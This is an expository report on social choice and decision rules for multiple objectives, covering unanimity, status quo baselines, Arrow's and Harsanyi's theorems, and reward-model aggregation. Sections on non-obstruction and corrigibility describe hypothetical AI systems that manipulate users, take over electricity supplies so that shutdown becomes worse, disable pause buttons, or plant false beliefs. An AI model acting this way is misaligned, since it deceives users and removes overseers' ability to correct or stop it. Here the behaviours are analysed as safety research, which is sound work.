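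Buchanan and Tullock accept less than unanimity for some decisions, because reaching full agreement takes time and people hold out for better terms. Someone choosing a constitution does not know which side they will be on in future votes, so they can weigh what they expect to gain in the majority against what they expect to lose in the minority. If bargaining takes enough time and effort, they may prefer majority rule, and everyone might agree to that in advance. For Buchanan and Tullock, the time and effort of reaching a decision is the only good reason to depart from unanimity.

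Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, concludes that government by consent is logically unattainable and a poor guide for constitutional theory. He traces the ideal from John Locke through Wicksell to Buchanan and Tullock, and thinks people cannot escape being subject to others' authority under any voting rule. Even leaving things alone has consequences for people who never agreed to it. If the person with objective u2 vetoes policy A, the person with objective u1 goes without a gain of 4 without having agreed to the veto.

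Brian Barry made a related point in 1965, that requiring unanimity gives the decision to whoever likes the default. His example was a railway compartment with no sign about smoking. The rule cannot be neutral between smokers and non-smokers, because one smoker can block a ban if smoking is allowed by default, and one non-smoker can block permission if it is not.

Wicksell accepted part of this. He wrote that a just tax presupposes a just distribution of property. Defenders of the default can also point to rights that a change would infringe, or to plans that people have made based on the present rules. These reasons justify protecting only particular features of the status quo, and consent alone does not establish them.

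### Which default?

So far this report has given "doing nothing" a value of zero under each objective without defining it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser use "status quo" both for doing nothing and for maintaining one's current or previous decision, but the two can differ. For example, a household whose fixed-price electricity contract is about to expire will move to new terms unless it acts to keep its present ones. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) mention two further candidates: the option chosen at the previous stage, if it is still available, and the goods a person already holds. In one of Bewley's versions of inertia, the starting point is what the person was already planning to do, which may involve a lot of action.

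The choice of what counts as doing nothing matters even more in public policy. Here zero stands for today's conditions continuing unchanged, and A and an even chance of A or B keep their earlier values. The table compares these two options with four accounts of what happens if the decision-maker does not act now.

| If the decision-maker does not act now | Value under u1, u2, u3 | Gain from A | Gain from the even lottery |
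|---|---|---|---|
| Today's conditions continue | 0, 0, 0 | 4, −1, 1: fails | 1.5, 1, 1: passes |
| Conditions get worse | −2, −2, −2 | 6, 1, 3: passes | 3.5, 3, 3: passes |
| Another authority adopts B | −1, 3, 1 | 5, −4, 0: fails | 2.5, −2, 0: fails |
| The decision-maker adopts the lottery a year later | 1.3, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.7, −1.8, 0.2: fails | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2: passes |

A passes only if conditions would otherwise get worse. The even lottery passes in three of the four rows but fails when another authority is ready to adopt B. In that row no mixture of the available options passes, because every mixture other than B itself gives less than 3 under u2. The lottery passes for any share of A from 0.2 to 0.75 when compared with today's conditions, but the share must be between 0.46 and 0.55 when the comparison is with postponing action by a year.

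A forecast of what would otherwise happen seems the better baseline for someone deciding whether to act. If the reservoir is silting up, its present capacity will not last, and comparing every plan with it would rule out plans that everyone has reason to want. But people can dispute a forecast, and they can influence it. An authority that announces it will adopt B if the talks fail makes every other plan harder to pass. A party able to make conditions worse for everyone can get bad plans accepted. Today's conditions are easier to verify and harder to manipulate, which is a reason to use them as the baseline where they would continue.

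### When the order of improvements decides where they end

The default also changes each time a plan passes. Suppose three more plans become available at different times. C gains 3, 1 and 1 over today's conditions, D gains 1, 2 and 1, and E gains 2, 3 and 2. All three dominate doing nothing.

If C comes first, the decision-maker adopts it as the new default. The decision-maker then rejects D and E, which would reduce the gain under u1 from 3 to 1 and 2 respectively, so the process ends at C. If D comes first, the decision-maker adopts it, rejects C because it is worse under u2, and ends at E, which is better than D under every objective. A person with objective u1 would rather have C first, while people with u2 or u3 would rather have D first. Whoever sets the agenda settles that dispute, even though every change adopted is unanimous.

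Bewley finds the same pattern in individual choice. When several undominated options improve on the starting point, a person may take any of them and will then refuse to switch to another. Two people with identical preferences can therefore end up keeping different options.

A decision-maker could avoid this by measuring every plan against the original default. Moving from C to E and back would then be allowed, since both plans dominate that default, and someone with objective u1 would have no protection against losing what they gained from C. With a moving default, no step makes anyone worse off, but early decisions rule out later ones.

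Someone who judges each new option only when it arrives, against their position at the time, can miss an improvement that every admissible view supports. In another of Bewley's examples, a person can borrow now against a future income of 3 or 5, and thinks the probability of the low income is between 1/6 and 1/3. If they ignore the possibility of insurance, borrowing 2 is an undominated choice. Then an insurer offers two units in the low-income case for every one given up in the high-income case. Buying this insurance is a slight loss at a probability of 1/6, so inertia leads them to decline. If they had planned from the start to borrow slightly more and to buy insurance if anyone offered it, they would have gained at every probability in the range, however small the chance of an offer.

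### Non-obstruction

In 2020 Alex Turner, who works on AI safety, applied the idea of unanimity to the decision to switch on an AI system. Its designers may not know exactly what they want from it, so he considers a set S of goals that they might have. He calls the system *non-obstructive* with respect to S if

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in S.

V_P(on) is a person's attainable utility for P with the AI switched on, which is the expected value they reach by following their own plan for pursuing P while the AI follows its policy. V_P(off) is their attainable utility for P without the AI. The condition corresponds to weak dominance.

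It differs from the dominance test in that the person's plan changes with the goal. Suppose that without an AI, the decision-maker in the running example can choose A, B or neither. The attainable utility is then 4 for u1, 3 for u2 and 1 for u3, although no single policy yields all three. An AI that imposed the even lottery would yield 1.5, 1 and 1. It would pass the dominance test against zero but obstruct both u1 and u2, because it would take away the choice.

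Turner illustrates this with a small game. People acting alone can get doughnuts or a dog, but not pancakes. If they switch on the AI, they get pancakes whatever they do. The third column below shows a different AI, which lets people choose any of the three outcomes. The numbers are 1 if people get what they want and 0 otherwise.

| What people want | AI off | AI that always makes pancakes | AI that offers all three |
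|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnuts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pancakes | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The AI's designers fix a single policy before anyone knows which goal is right. What people do depends on what they want, so a fixed policy can do well for many different goals only if the outcome still depends on what people do. Turner takes this to explain why AI researchers want systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct them or switch them off. On his account, corrigibility is valuable because it usually keeps a system from obstructing whatever goal its users turn out to have. But it is neither necessary nor sufficient for non-obstruction. A system that handed people resources and then shut down would be non-obstructive even if nobody could correct it, and a correctable system might act too fast for anyone to correct it.

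All the difficulties with the default apply here too. If another AI would soon destroy everything anyway, an AI that destroys everything first doesn't count as obstructing anyone. If people who left this AI off would simply start an almost identical one, the system is being compared with a near copy of itself. Turner answers by interpreting "off" reasonably, as what the designers could achieve by their own efforts over a limited period, such as a month. This convention is workable, but someone has to choose the baseline and defend it.

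### Goals that the default happens to serve well

Joe Collman objected that non-obstruction protects the wrong things. The rule allows an AI that changes attainable utility by (+1, 0, …, 0) across the goals but forbids one that changes it by (−1, +10, …, +10). If the goals are guesses at what one group of people wants, and nobody knows which is right, most people would surely choose the second AI.

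The problem becomes serious if the default serves some goals much better than others, as Collman expects it to. He argues that people will probably become very good at reshaping the world and may aim at the wrong target. In his deliberately silly example, they are on course to build a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles and will later regret it. Attainable utility for that goal is extremely high without the AI, and a non-obstructive AI must not lower it. The AI could not slow people down to give them time to think, and it might even have to take irreversible steps towards the utopia before they changed their minds.

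The rule can also require the AI to withhold useful information. Suppose people cannot yet tell whether they want P or Q, and their present plan is excellent for Q but achieves only 40 per cent as much for P. The AI knows of another plan that is 99 per cent as good for Q and far better for P. If the AI tells them about it, they will probably switch and achieve less for Q, so the rule forbids telling them.

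Turner disagreed that the default is so uneven. V_P(off) is what people could achieve if they deliberately pursued P, and he expected them to find reasonable ways of pursuing most goals. Collman answered that people can try hard for a goal and still fail disastrously, and that if the definition assumes they are competent, it offers no protection when they are not. Turner also said that he meant non-obstruction as a way to understand what makes corrigibility valuable, not as a rule for selecting AI systems. This weakens the objection, but it also implies that a designer should not adopt the condition as it stands.

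The two agreed that there was a problem and that a small margin would deal with the likely cases. For every goal in the set, the AI would have to preserve at least 98 per cent of the utility attainable without it. In the example of P and Q, it could then recommend the plan that is 99 per cent as good for Q. It could also let people deliberate for a long time, provided the delay reduced no goal's utility by more than 2 per cent. Collman noted that he had no general method for setting the margin.

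A percentage also depends on the arbitrary zero of each utility scale. If the default is worth 10 for some goal and the AI reduces that to 9.7, it preserves 97 per cent and fails. If 100 is added to every value, the same change is from 110 to 109.7, so the AI preserves 99.7 per cent and passes. Someone must therefore decide what counts as zero for each goal, such as the worst possible outcome, before applying the margin.

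### An AI that worsens its own baseline

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) turned non-obstruction into a formal condition on AI systems that people may want to shut down. In its model, the AI acts, a person decides whether to request shutdown, the AI responds, and the person receives some utility. Two properties are central. An AI is *obedient* if it is certain to shut down whenever the person requests it. It *ensures vigilance* if the person always requests shutdown when they would expect, given their information, to be better off with the AI shut down.

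In this model, a policy is non-obstructive if it does at least as well for the person as shutdown would, even when the person's utility function changes and their behaviour changes with it. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy meets this condition for every change that leaves the person vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The theorem partly confirms Michael Dennis's conjecture, made in a comment on Turner's proposal, that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

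The paper's running example shows why it is not enough for an AI to be right about what people want. A chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what the user said, so it shuts down exactly when it should. If the user's goal changes to simply being obeyed, the same policy has an expected value of −1 for the user, against 0 for shutting down, which makes it obstructive.

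The theorem leaves a gap because it compares the outcome with shutting the AI down after it has already acted, so the AI can pass by making shutdown worse. Suppose life without the AI was worth 0, but once the AI takes over a city's electricity supply, keeping it on is worth −3 and turning it off is worth −5. A vigilant user leaves it on, and the AI passes because −3 is better than −5. It would fail a comparison with never having been switched on. Carey and Everitt close the gap with a third property, *caution*, which requires that the expected utility of shutting the AI down never fall below a fixed neutral level. This level serves as a second baseline, which the AI's actions cannot change.

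Vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function, which the designers do not know. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who knew it could build a system to maximise it and would need instructions much less. They suggest several partial substitutes, such as training a system to explain the consequences of its plans and penalising actions that are large or hard to reverse.

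### Measuring power, or setting a floor

Another response is to stop comparing policies with a default. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI whose objective is to increase people's ability to reach many different goals. It doesn't try to learn which goals they actually have. Each goal is an event that a person might want to bring about, so its attainable utility is the probability of success, and every goal has the same natural zero.

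This measure of a person's power squares these probabilities, adds them up over all the goals, and takes the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can choose with certainty between two outcomes has a sum of 1² + 1² = 2, which is one bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, has a sum of 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which is zero bits. Squaring therefore rewards an AI for making outcomes reliable.

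In a small simulated world, a robot trained on this objective shared a space with one simulated human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, though it had no information about where the human wanted to go.

Because the measure adds up goals, such an AI would give up a little on one goal for large gains on the rest, a trade that Collman thought non-obstruction wrongly forbids. This also means that no single goal has a guarantee. Heitzig and Potham do try to protect each person's last choice. In their formula, a person with n certain options contributes −1/n to the total, so cutting someone from two options to one lowers the total by 1/2. Giving more options to one other person who already has two can't make up for this, because that person's contribution can rise only from −1/2 towards 0. But if two others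 each go from two options to eight, each contributes 3/8 more, and their combined gain of 3/4 outweighs the loss.

The objective also doesn't guarantee that people can stop the AI. Heitzig and Potham expect that the AI would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it. They think it might disable the pause button too if it judged its own help valuable enough, and might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call these effects undesirable, since they occur only when total power increases. Someone who wanted non-obstruction so that people could correct a mistaken AI would have less doubt that disabling the pause button is undesirable, because an AI overrating its own help is one of the mistakes they would want to correct.

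Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, keep a baseline but fix it in advance as a chosen level of expected future welfare. They assume that a society can combine its members' utilities into one measure of welfare, which requires the comparisons between people that the dominance test avoids. They call a policy *safe* if every action it might take leads, with high probability, to a situation from which the best possible policy could still reach the chosen level. Like non-obstruction, the condition concerns what remains attainable, so an action that wastes an opportunity still passes if society can recover from it.

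Testing an action against a fixed floor and against a default can give opposite results. Suppose attainable welfare is 100 now but will fall to 70 if nobody acts, and the floor is 80. An action that leads to 75 is better than doing nothing but breaches the floor. An action that leads to 85 is above the floor, although everyone may be worse off than today. Because the floor stays at 80, no one can get a bad action accepted by threatening to make the default worse, but the floor also doesn't protect gains above 80.

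Berdoz and Wattenhofer use the floor to filter an AI system's decisions, blocking every action that cannot be verified as safe. The less accurate the system's model of society, the fewer actions it can verify, and with a poor enough model it takes no action at all. They can guarantee that, with high probability, the required welfare is still attainable when this happens. That may not remain true for long if conditions are getting worse on their own.

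## Arrow's theorem and what rankings alone can settle

When a policy fails the dominance test, an obvious next step is to take a majority vote among the objectives. In the running example, u1 and u3 rank Policy A above doing nothing and u2 ranks it below, so A wins by two to one. B also beats doing nothing by two to one, so each policy wins by overruling one objective. A and B tie with each other, because u1 favours A, u2 favours B and u3 is indifferent.

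Voting does not always produce a ranking. Take three other objectives, v1, v2 and v3:

| | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | A | Doing nothing | B |
| v2 | B | A | Doing nothing |
| v3 | Doing nothing | B | A |

Majorities put A above doing nothing, doing nothing above B, and B above A. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three objectives rank another option above it. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that every way of combining rankings must violate at least one of a short list of conditions.

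### Arrow's conditions

Arrow considered rules that take one ranking from each of n people, or here from each of n objectives, and produce a single social ranking. A *profile* is a list of these n rankings. Write x ≽ᵢ y if objective i ranks x at least as high as y, and x ≻ᵢ y if it ranks x strictly higher. Without the subscript, the symbols refer to the social ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their now standard form:

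- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always complete and transitive, so it never leaves a gap and never cycles.
- *Weak Pareto*: if x ≻ᵢ y for every i, then x ≻ y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if each objective ranks x against y in the same way in two profiles, the social ranking of x against y is also the same in both.
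- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single i such that x ≻ᵢ y always implies x ≻ y.

If there are at least three options and finitely many objectives, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Arrow called the conditions value judgements and recognised that satisfying all of them is sometimes undesirable.

### The proof

A group of objectives is *decisive* for x over y if x ≻ y whenever all its members rank x above y, regardless of how the other objectives rank them. By weak Pareto, the group of all objectives is decisive for every pair. The proof shrinks this group until only one objective is left.

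The first step is to show that a group's power over one pair of options extends to every pair. Suppose society ranks A above doing nothing whenever everyone in a group G does and everyone outside G ranks them the other way. Now suppose the members of G rank A first, doing nothing second and B last, while everyone else ranks doing nothing above both A and B. Society then ranks A above doing nothing because of G's power over that pair, and doing nothing above B by weak Pareto, so by transitivity it ranks A above B. By independence, this result depends only on how people rank A against B, and people outside G could rank those two either way. G is therefore decisive for A over B. Similar profiles extend its power to all other pairs.

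**Step 2: a decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller one.** Split G into two parts, G1 and G2. Let G1 have the ranking v1, G2 the ranking v2, and everyone outside G the ranking v3. All of G ranks A above doing nothing, so the social ranking does too. If the social ranking also puts B above doing nothing, it agrees with G2 while everyone else ranks the two the other way, so by Step 1 G2 is decisive for every pair. Otherwise, by completeness, doing nothing is socially at least as good as B. Since A is above doing nothing, A is also above B. Only G1 ranks A above B, so G1 is decisive for every pair.

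**Step 3** is to repeat the process, starting from the whole group. Each round yields a smaller decisive group, until a single objective is decisive for every pair and is therefore a dictator.

This conclusion does not apply to majority voting among three objectives, because majority voting can violate transitivity. Any two objectives together are decisive and no single one is, so the profile in Step 2 produces a cycle.

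### If the social ranking may have gaps

Step 2 uses completeness to go from "B is not above doing nothing" to "doing nothing is at least as good as B". If the social ranking can leave the two options uncompared, the group may stop shrinking before it reaches one member.

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, worked out what happens then. He kept unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence, and required the social ranking to be transitive but not complete. Any such rule has exactly one *oligarchy*, a group with two kinds of power:

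- if all its members rank x above y, then x ≻ y;
- if even one member ranks x above y, then y is not socially at least as good as x.

If two members disagree about a pair, the pair therefore stays unranked, so each member has a veto.

To see why, let G be the smallest decisive group, and suppose some of its members rank doing nothing above A. Let these members put B between the two, and let the rest of G put B below both. Everyone outside G ranks B above A. All of G ranks doing nothing above B, so the social ranking does too, because G is decisive. If the social ranking put A at least as high as doing nothing, it would also put A above B, by transitivity. But only the rest of G ranks A above B, so they would be a smaller decisive group, which contradicts the choice of G.

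A dictator is an oligarchy with one member. A larger oligarchy shares power more widely but settles fewer comparisons, because all its members must agree. If each member ranks a pair by an independent coin toss, three members all agree a quarter of the time, and ten all agree one time in 512.

Weymark then adds *anonymity*, which requires the result to stay the same when people exchange rankings. Everyone must then belong to the oligarchy. He also strengthens weak Pareto so that x is at least as good as y if everyone ranks it at least as high, and strictly better if someone also ranks it higher. Only one rule satisfies all these conditions:

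x ≽ y exactly when x ≽ᵢ y for every i.

Pareto dominance is the only rule for anyone who wants to use only rankings, compare each pair separately, avoid cycles and treat all objectives alike.

Anonymity is easier to defend for citizens than for moral theories, since a person may find one theory much more credible than another. But even without anonymity, the theorem's other conditions prevent a theory's influence from varying with its credibility. A theory that someone thinks has a 1 per cent chance of being true is either in the oligarchy and has a full veto, or outside it and unable to block anything the members agree on.

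### Calling the gaps ties

Allan Gibbard had proved a similar theorem in 1969–70 but did not publish it until 2014, in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard 2014). He kept completeness and weakened transitivity, requiring it only for strict preference. The result is again an oligarchy, but when its members disagree about two options, the options are tied in the social ranking. He named the system a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the right of any member of the old Polish parliament to block a decision. *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness* (Duddy and Piggins 2016) quotes his remark that if everyone belongs to the oligarchy, social decision is "paralyzed by the slightest controversy".

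With anonymity and the stronger Pareto condition, Gibbard's approach leads to Amartya Sen's *Pareto extension rule*, which treats two options as tied whenever neither dominates the other. Under this rule, A+ and A both tie with doing nothing even though A+ is better than A, so these ties do not behave like ordinary equality. Weymark points out that the two approaches select the same undominated options when no individual is indifferent between any of them. But a decision-maker who takes the ties literally has no reason to refuse to swap A+ for doing nothing and then doing nothing for A, a loss that Bewley's inertia prevents.

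Vetoes also remain if we require only that strict social preferences never form a cycle. Blair and Pollak (1982) showed that if there are more options than people, somebody can veto at least a certain number of pairwise decisions. As the number of options grows, the share of pairs that some individual can veto approaches 100 per cent.

Duddy and Piggins suggest replacing yes-or-no social preferences with degrees. Under their proportional rule, the degree to which x is socially preferred to y is the share of people who prefer it, so a single objector can lower the degree below 1 but not to 0. Such a rule can satisfy their version of transitivity for degrees only if that version is weak enough. It also doesn't settle the choice in the cycle above, where the social preferences for A over doing nothing, doing nothing over B, and B over A all have degree 2/3.

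### Giving up a condition

People can avoid Arrow's conclusion by dropping unrestricted domain, if they know something about the rankings in advance. Suppose the reservoir operator must choose a low, medium or high water level, and each person has a favourite level and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting does not cycle among an odd number of such voters, and that the middle voter's favourite wins. With three options and no ties, this pattern requires some option that nobody ranks last. In the cycle, each option is last for someone, so no arrangement of the options along a line gives every voter this pattern.

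Water level is a single quantity, but most policies differ in several respects. Kim Border showed in 1984 that Arrow's conditions conflict again when policies vary without limit in more than one dimension, even if everyone prefers policies closer to their own ideal. Restricting the domain helps with narrow disputes, but someone must first show that the dispute is narrow.

Another possibility is to drop independence. Jean-Charles de Borda's method gives an option one point for each option ranked below it and adds up the points. In the cycle, all three options get 3 points. Now add a fourth option, D. If all three objectives rank D immediately below B, then B gets 6 points, doing nothing 5 and A 4. If they all rank D immediately below A, then A gets 6, B 5 and doing nothing 4. The winner changes from B to A, although no objective has changed its ranking of A, B and doing nothing, and every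 objective ranks D below the winner in both cases.

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed using Borda's method for a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct, when some of the theories supply only rankings. An option's score under a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The person multiplies each score by the theory's credence, meaning the probability they give to it, and adds up the results. If v1, v2 and v3 are theories with credences of 45, 35 and 20 per cent, the totals are:

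- A: 0.45 × 2 + 0.35 × 0 − 0.20 × 2 = 0.5
- B: −0.45 × 2 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.20 × 0 = −0.2
- doing nothing: 0.45 × 0 − 0.35 × 2 + 0.20 × 2 = −0.3

A wins, although theories with a combined credence of 55 per cent rank B above it. Under this method, unlike an oligarchy, a theory's influence grows gradually with its credence. But the scores depend on how finely the person divides up the options, as D illustrates. MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord later suggested assigning each option a size, so that splitting one plan into two near copies would not change the result, but someone then has to justify the sizes. The method also treats doing nothing as one more option, and it counts a theory's strong objection to a plan only through the plan's position in that theory's ranking.

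Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, rejects a different assumption, that one fixed social preference relation should determine the choice from every set of options. He argues that Arrow's case for independence undermines any reason for requiring this. A group with the rankings v1, v2 and v3 could then choose A when the only alternative is doing nothing, and B when the only alternative is A, without contradicting itself. It would still need a rule for choosing when all three options are available.

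Finally, a rule may use more than rankings. Measuring each person's utility is not enough if the units can't be compared between people. For any two options, the measurements then show only whether each person gains or loses, which the rankings already show. Weymark reports Sen's proof that Arrow's theorem still holds in this case and says that the oligarchy results extend to it in the same way.

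Which lotteries pass the dominance test depends on the utilities as well as the rankings. If we replace B with the weaker plan from the earlier example, which loses 5 under u1 and gains 1 under u2 and u3, all three rankings stay the same, but no mixture passes any more. So we can't tell from the rankings alone whether a compromise exists.

If the units are even roughly comparable, the rule can weigh gains against losses. Suppose a unit of u2 is worth between half a unit and two units of u1, and u1 and u3 have the same unit. The total gain from A is then at least 4 − 2 + 1 = 3, so A beats doing nothing at every rate in that range. Sen studied partial comparisons of this kind in 1970. They rank more pairs than dominance does, though not always every pair, but the chosen range needs a justification. Harsanyi's theorem gives a reason to add utilities, but not a reason to choose any particular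 range.

### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for every profile. It does not imply that every disagreement leads to a cycle, though William Riker and others have taken it to show that the will of the people is an incoherent idea. In the running example, majority voting gives a consistent ranking, and the even lottery between A and B is better than doing nothing under all three objectives.

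Arrow considered all profiles for a practical reason: people often have to choose a procedure before they know what anyone wants. This reason applies to a constitution, but less clearly to an analyst who already has a list of objectives. Ian Little objected in 1952 that if tastes change, the new social ranking need not bear any particular relation to the old one. Without such a relation, independence has no force. In 1976, Robert Parks and, separately, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng published impossibility theorems for a single profile. Instead of independence, these theorems assume that if everyone ranks x against y as they rank z against w, the social ranking must also treat the two pairs alike. Someone who thinks that the size or kind of a loss matters can reject that assumption.

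### Reward models that reverse a unanimous preference

Developers of AI chatbots often ask people to compare pairs of responses, then fit a *reward model* to the comparisons, which gives each response a number. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers response a to response b is eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᵇ⁾), where r is the reward. When people disagree, fitting one reward to all their answers amounts to combining their rankings.

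Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that the fitted reward can rank a response above another that every participant prefers. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of a response's measured features and that each participant also ranks responses by such a sum. The following numbers adapt their example, with ε standing for a very small amount:

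| Response | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −ε | ε/2 |

There are also near copies of a and b, each with ε less of the first feature. Two thirds of the participants give the features weights of 1 and 4, so they prefer a to b and b to c. The others use weights of −1 and 0, so their preferences are reversed. Both groups prefer c′ to c by ε.

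The two groups split two to one on every comparison among a, b and c, so the best fit spaces their rewards evenly. Since b differs from a only in the first feature but from c in both, even spacing requires a positive weight on the first feature and zero weight on the second. If ε is small enough, the near copies hardly change these weights. Response c′ has less of the first feature than c, so it gets a lower reward even though every participant prefers c′ to c.

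Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen with a broad class of convex loss functions, which penalise a model for disagreeing with the comparisons. Their published proof contains an incorrect value, but Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) report in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that correcting it restores the result. The failure comes from the restricted form of the reward, not from Arrow's theorem. If the model can give each response any reward and people compare every pair, Bradley–Terry fitting reproduces the Borda ranking, which respects unanimity.

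Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain that disagreement penalises large differences in reward, which limits the weights the model can use. Comparisons between very different responses, or along directions common in the data, have the most influence, and a close comparison on which everyone agrees may have little. More flexible models do not necessarily help, since the failure persists for polynomials of any fixed degree and for some simple neural networks of fixed width. Hollender and Kraiczy guarantee the Pareto condition when:

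- the voters' preferences and the reward are both linear in the features;
- the differences between compared responses point in all directions equally often and have equal length;
- the loss function is convex, differentiable, never decreasing, bounded below and rising at zero;
- at least two voters have preferences that point in different directions.

Under these conditions, if a reward of a given size reverses a unanimous preference, one can reduce every voter's loss by rotating it towards the direction that everyone prefers, so it was not the best fit. Uniform directions are not enough if the lengths vary with direction. Even under all four conditions, the reward can disagree with a consistent majority ranking.

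Real data are unlikely to be so evenly spread. Nasipuri and colleagues instead add a separate correction to each response's reward, using a linear programme to find the smallest total correction that makes the rewards respect unanimous preferences and, as far as cycles allow, majority preferences. These corrections do not help with responses outside the data, so the researchers also developed a method that penalises errors in the linear part. On a dataset of real annotators' preferences, this method produced 16 per cent fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than the standard linear fit. Anyone who needs the Pareto condition to hold would still need to check the trained model.

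### Eckersley's argument against utility functions

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have utility functions or any other complete ranking of outcomes. He sets Arrow's theorem aside because AI systems may be free of some of the constraints behind it. (He includes incentive compatibility among these, but it is not one of Arrow's conditions.) He relies instead on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. One of these theorems uses four plausible conditions, including that adding lives worth living while making everyone else better off does not make things worse. Together, the conditions create a cycle of comparisons from a very happy population to a larger, less equal one, then to a huge population with lives barely worth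 living, and back to the first. Any complete ranking must therefore violate at least one condition.

Eckersley proposes either leaving gaps in the system's ranking or having the system assign probabilities to rankings, and he proves how much uncertainty each approach requires. The cycle of A, doing nothing and B illustrates both results. With gaps, the system must leave at least two of the three comparisons open. If it left open only the comparison between B and A, ranking A above doing nothing and doing nothing above B would still imply that A ranks above B. With probabilities, at least one of the three comparisons must have a probability of 1/3 or more of being reversed, because every complete ranking reverses at least one of them. For a cycle of n steps, the bound is 1/n.

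These results are sound, but they do not show that a system without a utility function would act better. Such a system avoids contradicting one condition by failing to affirm at least two, and it still has to act. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking people, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, and he admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing may itself be one of the options the system cannot rank. A system can also assign probabilities to objectives and still have a utility function, because the probability-weighted average of objectives with comparable units is itself a utility function. Eckersley's argument is therefore strongest when there is no justified way to compare the objectives, since a complete ranking then contains trade-offs that nobody has defended.

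He also conjectures that powerful agents certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, while uncertain agents will do so only if others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The theorems do not support this. Control over resources is useful for many goals, so taking it from people could be an improvement under every objective in a badly chosen set. An agent that acted only when an action was an improvement under every objective would then take it.

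## Harsanyi's theorem and weighted sums of objectives

Arrow looked for a rule that turns any list of rankings into one ranking, and found that every such rule violates some reasonable condition. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, got a positive answer to a narrower question. If a planner uses expected utility to rank policies on a group's behalf, and never goes against the group when it is unanimous, the planner must be maximising a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

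### The theorem and its proof

Let u1, …, un be the objectives and u0 the planner's own utility function. All of them rank policies by expected utility, using the same probabilities. (The result breaks down when people disagree about the probabilities.) The planner may respect unanimity in a weaker or stronger form:

- *Pareto indifference*: if P and Q have the same expected utility under every objective, the planner is indifferent between them.
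- *Pareto preference*: if P does at least as well as Q under every objective, the planner ranks P at least as high as Q.
- *Strong Pareto*: Pareto preference holds, and the planner ranks P strictly higher if it also does better under at least one objective.

In each case there are weights w1, …, wn and a constant c such that

u0 = w1·u1 + … + wn·un + c.

*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that Harsanyi used the indifference condition. This condition allows weights of either sign, so even a planner who deliberately works against someone can satisfy it. Under Pareto preference one can choose nonnegative weights, and under strong Pareto, positive weights.

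Harsanyi's original proof relied on implicit assumptions the result does not need. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) gives a direct proof with a separating hyperplane, the same tool used to show when no mixture passes the dominance test. With finitely many outcomes, a proof of this kind for Pareto preference runs as follows.

1. Treat each utility function as a point, with one coordinate per outcome. Let C be the set of all non-negative weighted sums of u1, …, un, with any constant added. C is convex and includes its boundary.
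2. Suppose u0 lies outside C. A flat surface then separates it from C, so there is a list of numbers d, one per outcome, for which Σ d(x)·u(x) is at least zero for every u in C but Σ d(x)·u0(x) is negative.
3. C contains the constant functions 1 and −1, so the numbers in d must add up to zero. After rescaling, the positive entries of d add up to 1 and form a lottery P. The negative entries, without their minus signs, form a lottery Q.
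4. Every objective values P at least as highly as Q, but the planner values Q more. This contradicts Pareto preference, so u0 must belong to C.

For Pareto indifference, one adds −u1, …, −un to the functions that generate C and repeats the argument.

A planner who values doing nothing at 0, A at 2 and B at −1 gives u1 a weight of 5/11 and u2 a weight of −2/11. Including u3 cannot remove the negative weight, because u3 is a positive combination of u1 and u2. The theorem therefore implies that this planner sometimes rejects a Pareto improvement. A lottery with a 20 per cent chance of A and an 80 per cent chance of B gains 0, 2.2 and 1 under the three objectives, but the planner values it at 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and turns it down.

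### Why the theorem does not contradict Arrow

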